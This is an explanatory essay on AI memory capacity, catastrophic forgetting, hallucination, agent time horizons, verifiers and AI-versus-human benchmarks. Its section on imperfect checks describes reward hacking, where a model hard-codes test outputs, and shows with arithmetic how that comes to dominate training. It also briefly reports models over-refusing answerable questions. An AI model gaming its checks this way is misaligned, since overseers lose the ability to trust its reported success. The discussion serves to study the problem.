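| External files and search | Any text, exactly, for as long as somebody keeps it | Whatever the system never wrote down or cannot find | Searching, and space in the context window for the results |

The context window comes closest to the popular idea of a perfect memory, because the text in it stays exactly as it was. But long contexts take a lot of computation. In the standard design, the model compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A thousand tokens require about 500,000 comparisons, and a million require about 500 billion.

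A model can also have a fact in its context window and fail to use it. At each step the model divides its attention among the tokens, in shares that add up to 100%. If the relevant token gets 1,000 times as much weight as any other, its share is about 50% among 1,000 tokens but only about 1% among 100,000. Real models compute many such sets of shares and can learn to make sharper distinctions, so recall doesn't have to fall this steeply, but attention is still divided among more tokens as the window fills.

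Nelson Liu and colleagues measured this kind of failure in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it was near the beginning or the end. In the worst cases, with twenty or thirty documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than when it had no documents and relied on its weights alone. Developers have since trained models for much longer inputs, so the size of the drop in 2023 is a poor guide to the systems of 2026. But the study does show that the length of a context window measures only how much text a model can accept, and that recall over that length needs a separate test.

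External files let an agent store what it learns, but retrieving it later is a new problem. The agent has to recognise that something is worth recording, find the note when it becomes relevant, and act on it. If it managed each of these 90% of the time, it would apply a lesson about 73% of the time. Finding the note is especially hard when the agent does not know there is anything to look for. A mathematician, by contrast, may recall an old argument because it resembles her current problem in a way she could not have expressed as a search query.

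Files work best for facts. Li cites earlier work in which models were unreliable on less popular facts when they relied on their weights, but succeeded when they looked the facts up. Skills, such as swimming, are harder to write down. A model can follow written instructions for a new technique, but it has to read them again each time because following them doesn't adapt its weights to the technique. This is consistent with GPT-5 scoring zero on long-term memory storage in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

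### How much the weights can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits a model's weights can store, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds. They trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to discover, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They then calculated how much the trained model could shorten each string. If a string takes 1,000 bits to write out and only 200 with the model's help, the model holds 800 bits of it. As they enlarged the dataset, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with twice the precision raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra digits did not increase how much the model could memorise.

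*Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured memory capacity with artificial facts, in a form such as "USA, capital, Washington D.C.", and found a limit of 2 bits per weight. It estimated that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per weight for models that had to memorise random labels. Evidently, no single capacity applies to every network and kind of material.

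For a model with a trillion weights, the first two measurements imply

10¹² × 2 bits = 2 trillion bits = 250 gigabytes,

10¹² × 3.6 bits = 3.6 trillion bits = 450 gigabytes.

At 0.8 bits per weight, the capacity would be 100 gigabytes. All of these figures are extrapolations, and the one based on Morris and colleagues is a long one, because their largest model had 1.5 billion weights. The figures are also upper limits for facts, because a useful model needs some of its capacity for grammar and reasoning. Even so, 2 trillion bits is 2,000 times the estimate Bostrom gives for a human brain. If that estimate is anywhere near right, machines already store far more than people do.

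The same arithmetic applies to Hinton's trillion bits. If every exchange between copies added a trillion bits of knowledge, a model with a trillion weights would be full by the fourth exchange. Training involves far more updates than that, so the knowledge gained from each must be a small fraction of the data sent.

Even a large model can store only a small fraction of its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights, trained on around 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about one part in 2,000. If a good compression program shrank the text to a tenth of its size, the model could still hold only about one part in 200. Morris and colleagues also studied membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given passage was in its training data. They predict that most modern models were trained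 on too much text for this to work reliably on an average passage, whereas it would work easily on a model that retained all its training data.

Li tested what models retain by asking 1,400 factual questions, graded by obscurity. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, scores rose with the logarithm of size, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of weights by the same factor. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist whose papers had 10 to 50 citations. Newer models were no better than older ones of the same size. Li argues that a better method can make reasoning more compact, but storing a founding year from the last 500 years takes about 9 bits however well the model reasons.

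To remove ambiguous questions, Li dropped any that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This filter may make the link between model size and score look more consistent than it is. It is less likely to explain why models of the same size did not improve over time, since that comparison is between models of different generations.

A model given more material in a limited time can even retain less in total. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of adapters with random sequences, and counted a sequence only once the model could encode it in fewer than 704 bits. One model's adapter reached 2 bits per weight, which may be below its true capacity. But for several other models, the measured capacity on the largest dataset was zero. In one of them, the adapter had learned the general statistics of the random sequences but no single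 sequence well enough to count.

### Catastrophic forgetting

New training can erase a network's old learning long before the network is full, which makes the limits on capacity more serious. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a network with two weights is enough to show how it happens.

The network's two weights, a and b, both start at 0. The network answers question A with the value of a, and question B with a + b. The correct answers are 1 and 3. Training on A alone sets a to 1. The network now answers B with 1, which is too low by 2. Ordinary training on B raises both weights equally, since both contribute equally to the answer, and stops at a = 2 and b = 1. The answer to B is now right, but the answer to A has changed to 2. Setting a = 1 and b = 2 would have answered both questions correctly. The network lost the correct answer to A because the training on B did nothing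 to preserve it.

One remedy is to keep training on A while the network learns B. Trained on both questions, the network settles at a = 1 and b = 2. For a large model, this means storing old data and training on it again, which becomes more expensive as the old data accumulates. Another remedy is to protect the weights that matter for old knowledge. If a stays fixed while the network learns B, then b rises to 2 and the network answers both questions correctly. With a trillion weights, it is hard to know which ones to protect.

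Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed discuss these problems in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview. Javed says that updating a whole model on a single example damages its previous knowledge. As he understands it, the coding company Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and making one update from a large batch. That works for a shared product, but a person who wants to teach her own copy something specific has only one stream of experience to train it on.

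Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes giving every weight its own step size, which the network learns, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. He would combine this with continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps adding units with random weights during training. The new units address a separate problem, in which a network gradually loses its initial variety and becomes worse at learning anything new. Sutton and Javed have founded a company to develop these ideas and hope to combine them successfully in the next couple of years, so "curable" is a prediction by people with a stake in it. Javed also doubts that the methods could be applied to an existing model, because the network has to learn its step sizes from the beginning.

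A more modest result comes from *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), by Jessy Lin and colleagues. They taught a language model new facts and retested it on a standard set of older questions. Its score on the older questions fell by 89% when training changed all the weights, and by 71% when training changed only an adapter. They then used a model with a large bank of memory slots, and updated only the slots that the new facts activated much more than ordinary text did. This model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the older questions fell by only 11%.

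This is strong evidence that better methods can greatly reduce forgetting, but the result is still far from a machine that never forgets. If each round of learning erased 11% of what remained, less than a third would be left after ten rounds. Losses may not compound so regularly, but a system that learns every day must lose almost nothing each round. Forgetting also occurs in ordinary chatbot development, which involves several stages of training. Li cites a 2025 study in which models' recall of facts got worse from one stage of later training to the next.

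### Whether forgetting is useful

Some people argue that a perfect memory would be a handicap, because understanding means discarding details. A child who memorised the answers to a hundred sums would know less arithmetic than one who forgot them all and learned how to add. If that is generally true, machines that remembered everything would understand less.

Morris and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised small datasets. Once a dataset held more information than the model could store, the model memorised particular passages less and began to learn patterns it could reuse. Around the same point, errors on unseen text showed double descent, in which they fall, rise and then fall again as the balance between data and model size changes. The models seem to have moved towards general rules because they were short of memory.

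However, these experiments compared models trained on different amounts of data. The results support giving a model far more examples than it can memorise, but they do not show that forgetting improves a model that has already learned general rules. Catastrophic forgetting can also destroy a general rule or a useful skill as easily as a trivial detail.

A machine can also generalise in its weights and keep the details elsewhere. A model that has learned to add can leave the hundred sums in a file and look them up if needed. People do this with notebooks, but machines can do it much faster and on a far larger scale. The benefit of forgetting is therefore a reason to be careful about what goes into the weights, but a weak objection to machines with perfect records.

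The better case for forgetting concerns things that have stopped being true. Javed gives the example of people who lose their internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, because their way of walking depended on it, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. The brain gives up something that had worked for decades. A machine that protected all its old weights would struggle to do the same. (Whether what a machine retains was correct in the first place belongs to the argument from error-free learning.)

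### Remembering everything while still learning

Any machine with a fixed number of weights will eventually run out of room if it keeps learning unrelated facts. Sutton and Javed believe that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, so an agent can only hold approximations and has to keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Adding weights postpones the limit but requires more hardware. Javed thinks that with current technology, just holding a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts, the power on which he and Sutton hope to run an entire mind. Moving facts to files takes fewer resources, but only if the machine gets much better at recognizing when to look for them.

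Learning separately also conflicts with sharing. Copies can pool gradients easily because they are identical. If each copy kept learning from its own user, the copies would grow less alike, and averaging them would make less and less sense. One copy might learn that a laboratory labels its samples by date, and another that a different laboratory labels them by patient. Each lesson is correct for its own laboratory, but averaging them would help neither. To get the full benefit Hinton describes, engineers would need a way to share the lessons that apply everywhere and keep the local ones in the copies that learned them.

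Continued learning also makes quality control harder. Sutton points out that developers now correct a language model during training and then freeze it, which keeps its knowledge in order. A model that changed every day could lose an ability between tests, and someone would have to detect the loss.

Developers could guard against permanent loss by saving the weights after every update. But an old copy would lack everything learned later, and the newest copy might be unable to do something that an old one could. In that case, the copies together would preserve everything the system had learned, but no single copy would have all of it.

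## The argument from error-free learning

A machine that keeps everything it learns also keeps its mistakes, so the popular argument adds that machines learn without error. This could mean that a machine executes its instructions without slips, that it never makes the same mistake twice, or that nothing it has learned is false. These claims need separate evidence, because one can be true of a machine when the others are false.

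### Executing without slips

Caltech is right that computers make no mathematical errors, as long as the program is correct and the hardware does not fail. But in his 1950 paper, Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a fault makes the machine do something its designers did not intend, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine works as designed but outputs something false. He expected any machine that generalises from examples, as scientists do, to make occasional errors of conclusion.

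Language models generalise from examples, so they can be wrong even when the computer does every multiplication correctly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is 1, but in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and two other chatbots gave answers as high as 6 and 7. These models were from the first half of 2025. A model that can run code can get the count from a one-line program, but it can still fail to use a program when it needs one, or write the wrong one.

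### Never making the same mistake twice

Under strict conditions, a machine can guarantee that it will make only a limited number of mistakes. The computer scientist Nick Littlestone proved guarantees of this kind in 1988, in what researchers call the mistake-bound model. A learner sees one case at a time, predicts yes or no, and then finds out the right answer. It starts with a finite set of hypotheses, H. Each hypothesis is a rule that answers yes or no in every case. One of them is correct, but the learner does not know which. The halving algorithm repeats two steps:

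1. Predict whatever most of the remaining hypotheses predict.
2. On finding out the right answer, discard every hypothesis that got it wrong.

When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses were wrong too, so each mistake removes at least half of them. After M mistakes, at most |H|/2^M hypotheses are left. The correct one always survives, so this number is at least 1, and therefore

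M ≤ log₂|H|.

With a million hypotheses, log₂|H| is about 19.9, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many cases it sees. It also never gets the same case wrong twice, because every hypothesis it keeps agrees with all the answers so far.

The guarantee holds only if the correct rule is among the hypotheses. A program that considers only temperature and concentration will never learn that a reaction fails on humid days. The feedback also has to be right, since a single mislabelled sample can make the algorithm discard the correct rule for good. Finally, the same case must always have the same answer. If a drug helps 70% of patients who look identical on every available measurement, even the best possible rule will mispredict 30% of them.

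Including every possible rule would guarantee that the correct one is included. Suppose that each case consists of 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient. There are 2³⁰ possible patients, or about a billion, and a rule assigns yes or no to each, so there are 2 to the power of 2³⁰ possible rules. The limit is then about a billion mistakes, one for every possible patient. A useful guarantee needs a narrower set of rules, which may leave out the correct one.

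Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth later found a method that copes with noise. When a hypothesis makes a mistake, the method halves its voting weight instead of discarding it. If the best hypothesis makes m mistakes, the learner makes at most about 2.41 × (m + log₂|H|) mistakes. With a million hypotheses, the best of which is wrong 50 times, the limit is about 168 mistakes. This limit is no longer fixed, because it rises with the number of mistakes the best hypothesis makes.

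Today's language models have no such guarantee. Training shifts their weights gradually instead of eliminating wrong rules, and later training can undo a correction, as the research on forgetting shows. A conversation does not change the weights, so a chatbot that accepts a correction may repeat the mistake in a new conversation.

### Learning nothing false

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and some of it is false. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that matches the statistics of its training text well would still make errors if every sentence in that text were true. They focus mainly on hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model produces. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research that cited invented cases.

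The proof relates producing statements to judging them. Let V be the set of true statements and E the set of plausible false ones. A test consists half of true statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half of false ones picked at random. To use the model as a judge, count a statement as true if the model's probability of producing it is above 1/|E|. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ,

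where err is the probability that the model produces a falsehood and err_judge is the fraction of the test that the judge gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and the probability that those statements have in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this gap is small after the first round of training.

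The judge can go wrong by accepting false statements or by rejecting true ones. The model has a probability above 1/|E| of producing each false statement the judge accepts, so if the judge accepts 10% of them, the model produces falsehoods at least 10% of the time. The model hardly ever produces the true statements the judge rejects, so the probability they should have had must go to other statements. In a well-calibrated model, it cannot go to statements the judge accepts, so nearly all of it goes to false ones.

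With birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. If the judge is wrong about 10% of birthday statements, the model must produce wrong birthdays at least 19.7% minus δ of the time. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a general rule, so the judge does badly on any birthday missing from the training text.

Counting the facts that appear only once gives an estimate of how many are missing. The method goes back to I. J. Good and also bears Turing's name. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after its first round of training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday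 three times and told it to answer only if it knew the date. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

The theorem is consistent with some systems never hallucinating. A model that always answers "I don't know" or only copies random passages of true text makes no errors, but it is a poor model of language. Later training could teach a good model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think this has not worked well enough because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing birthdays at random then earns an average of one point per 365 questions, while abstaining earns none.

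They propose changing the scoring of the main existing tests to stop penalising abstention. They think adding a few special tests for hallucination would not be enough, because developers would still optimise for all the others. Suppose a test gave one point for a right answer, took away three for a wrong one, and gave none for abstaining. A guess with probability p of being right would earn p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. A model trained for a high score would then learn to abstain whenever it was less than 75% sure.

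A cautious model may decline questions that it could have answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-item test in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had no hallucinations after an instruction to abstain when appropriate, but both were over-cautious on 10% of answerable items. The older GPT-3.5-turbo still hallucinated 6% of the time. The test was small and these models were already old in 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the latest systems. A single "current hallucination rate" would be misleading, because the rate depends heavily on how obscure the questions are and whether the model can look things up.

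### How errors add up over long tasks

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the steps are independent and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

With 99.9% reliability per step, the chance of success would be 90%. An agent could get the same improvement by noticing and repairing nine out of ten of its mistakes, since only one step in 1,000 would then leave an uncorrected mistake. People also make mistakes in long projects, and much of their success comes from catching those mistakes in time.

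The research organisation METR measures how well agents do on longer tasks. It has skilled professionals complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon uses a success rate of 80%. METR (2026) fits a curve equivalent to

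p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The chance of success is then p = 2^(−t/h), where t is the time the task takes a human and h is the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon would always be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close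 enough given the noise in the data.

The constant-failure-rate model fits Claude Opus 4.5, a later system from the same company, Anthropic, much less well. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. For tasks of 27 minutes, the model predicts 94% success, while METR's curve gives 80%. The 289-minute estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours. But even 109 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, still above METR's 27.

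### Why a constant failure rate does not fit

By February 2026, Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data had persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant failure rate, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton used the formula p = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, which is closer to the actual 27 minutes but still too long. Ord had expected Opus 4.5's k to be closer to the human value and was puzzled that it was not.

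A falling curve of this kind doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent never fails at half of all tasks and has a constant failure rate, with a half-life of 37 minutes, on the other half. It would succeed at 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute ones, matching both of METR's figures for Opus 4.5, even though its failure rate never changes during a task. (It would also succeed at half of all year-long tasks, so this cannot be the full explanation.) *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that if METR's curve is right and the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the whole curve.

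METR's own data suggest that tasks do differ in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures therefore came partly from chance errors and partly from tasks it could not do.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information than a single curve. Zhao used them to test whether the failure rate falls or stays constant, and for five leading models in METR's older data, the results were evidence against both. In the newer data, the result depended on where the human times came from. The method also relies on assumptions that researchers cannot check with the data, so it remains unknown whether agents become more or less reliable as they work. Zhao thinks researchers will have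 to test agents on the same task at several lengths to find out.

For work that needs high reliability, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of formula. With Opus 4.5's two horizons, METR's curve implies a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, while a constant failure rate implies about 4 minutes. Both figures are extrapolations. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and one broken task could distort the result. A high 50% horizon is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do even short tasks with almost no errors.

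### The newest time horizons

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its tasks. METR had already said that it had too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5. For the next model, Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to show where its limit was.

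In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities still grew exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

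The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. This may help to explain the odd result for Opus 4.5. Its 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within that range, where a small change in performance could move the horizon a long way. The human times are also uncertain. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

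METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. The people whose completion times METR used were also new to each task, so an experienced employee might be much faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which covers the company's own research, suggests that these differences matter. It estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Despite this fast improvement, the agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, months after METR's best measured horizon had passed 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. The comparison between OpenAI's and METR's figures is rough,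 since the tasks and scoring differ, but METR's own caveats also suggest that AI does worse on real work than on METR's tasks.

### Checking answers

A system that often makes mistakes can still deliver only correct answers if a verifier catches the mistakes. A verifier is any procedure for checking whether a proposed answer is right, such as a test suite for a computer program. With a perfect verifier, the system can retry until an answer passes. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being right, 44 attempts give a 99% chance that at least one is. Retrying doesn't help with tasks at which the system always fails, such as the one-third of the longer tasks that GPT-5 failed on every attempt.

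Checking every step is much more efficient than checking only the end result. If a task has 1,000 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, the whole task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If a verifier checks each step and the agent repeats any step that fails, the agent needs only about 1,010 steps in total. Long mathematical proofs and large programs are good candidates because people can split them into parts and check each part. A business plan is a poor candidate because people may not know for years whether the first decision was right.

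Verifiers can also provide the score for reinforcement learning. The best-known early success was AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It started with the rules of each game and random play, then played millions of games against itself, looking several moves ahead. Training on these games adjusted its neural network to predict the winner better and to favor the moves that the search had rated best. It went on to beat the strongest existing programs. AlphaZero made many mistakes along the way, and it learned from the games its own side lost as well as the ones it won. It could learn from so many mistakes because the rules of a game identify the winner correctly, immediately and with almost no computation.

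Developers now train language models in a similar way on mathematics problems with known answers and on programming tasks with automatic tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up around the time the first of these reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's November results on judgement fit this pattern. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to produce any kind of answer that can be checked, so whether AI will outperform humans at every task depends partly on how many tasks have a good way to check answers.

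### When the check is imperfect

Most verifiers make mistakes, and these matter most on hard problems, where few of a system's answers are right. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts 5% of wrong ones. If half of a system's answers are right, about 95% of those that pass will be right. If only 1% are right, then out of 10,000 answers the verifier accepts 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so only 17% of those that pass are right. A system that kept trying until something passed would usually end up with a wrong answer, so a check that works well on exercises may be nearly useless on research problems. A program that checks formal proofs is the nearest thing to an error-free verifier, but few tasks outside mathematics and software have anything like it.

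Training makes the problem worse, because a model can learn to satisfy the verifier instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs. That program would pass every test but fail on any other input.

A simplified example shows how quickly this can take over. Suppose a model tries to solve a problem honestly in 99% of its attempts, with a 10% chance of success. In the other 1%, it exploits a loophole that always passes. Each round of training changes how often the model uses each approach in proportion to that approach's pass rate, so the ratio of loophole attempts to honest ones grows tenfold. After three rounds, the model uses the loophole in 91% of its attempts. Its pass rate has risen from 11% to 92%, which looks like great progress, but the share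 of problems it really solves has fallen from about 10% to under 1%.

The right-or-wrong scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise has a similar flaw, since it rewards a lucky guess as much as knowledge. A confident answer can also fool human graders if they do not notice its error. METR looks for reward hacking in its own tests by using language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. That is feasible for the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations, but training can involve far more attempts than people could read. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on automatic checks, which a model can also learn to exploit.

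## Tests and contests that compare AI systems with humans

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most benchmarks only rank AI systems against one another, so a high score is no evidence that a machine beats people. Comparing AI systems with people requires both to do the same tasks, and the result depends on which people take part, how the testers chose the tasks, and what help each side gets.

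ARC-AGI-3 is a good example because its makers have published a lot about both the humans and the AI systems being compared. Each task is a small computer game on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would not help. They also aimed to exclude any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts.

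The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes:

score = (h / a)²,

where h is a human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI system took. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a little extra, up to a cap, and later levels count for more than early ones. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, only moves in the game count, so a system can reason for as long as it likes between moves without losing points.

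### Who the humans are

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco to set a human baseline. Each person had one attempt per game, and usually ten to fifteen people tried each game. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means only that at least two people solved each one. People finished 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%, and in one of these games only 2 of 14 people succeeded. The public games are also easier than the ones ARC Prize keeps private for testing AI systems.

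The baseline, h, is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level. Because it excludes everyone who got stuck, it is a higher standard than the average person's performance, but it is still much lower than the best person's. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, then switched to the median because a single lucky run could set the baseline. The median is a sensible measure of typical human performance, but a system can beat it without outperforming every human at the task.

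### What the harness allows

A language model cannot play a game without a harness, the software that shows it the screen, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* therefore treats a score as the joint result of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring method.

OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. It explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth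 as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter kept its hidden reasoning between moves and summarised long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the private games used to test commercial models:

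| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

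Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* say that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. This is a weak objection to the ARC-AGI-3 result because the Provider Adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, contains no advice about the games. A harness that lets the model remember its earlier thinking also seems fairer for comparing it with people, who can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike.

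The objection is much stronger when people design a harness for particular games. In one early experiment, researchers built harnesses after studying three public games. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. The people who worked out the strategy deserve much of the credit for the 97.1%.

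Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. Many reports, including one by the technology site TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW later explained the mistake in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's comparable score was 62.7%, still a very large improvement in about two months.

Later models have also scored far above March's best result of 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. The list does not name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 nearly matches Astra's best score with the Provider Adapter, so these scores probably come from similar conditions.

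With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but it cost more than the human testers. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. On this test, Astra met the ability part of the definition of high-level machine intelligence but not the cost part.

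### Mathematics and expert knowledge

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% by June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra (TNW, 2026). OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, a conflict of interest noted by Vellum, a software company. This conflict is a reason to prefer Epoch AI's own tests to OpenAI's, but it cannot explain the high score of Fable 5, which a rival company made.

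In 2025, Epoch AI gave teams of mathematicians and strong students four and a half hours to work on a selection of problems from the easier tiers. The average team solved about 19% of them, and the teams together solved about 35%. Nobody could expect a small team to do well across so many branches of mathematics in an afternoon. A specialist with several weeks might solve a Tier 4 problem in her own field, so the machine's score shows that it works faster and across more fields than any person, but not that it is better than every specialist.

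The questions in Humanity's Last Exam come from experts in many different fields, and no single person could answer most of them. The exam's creators kept only questions that leading AI models of the time could not answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a score of 53.3% for Fable 5 in June 2026. Because the exam left out questions that earlier models could answer, this score does not mean that Fable 5 knows about half of what experts know.

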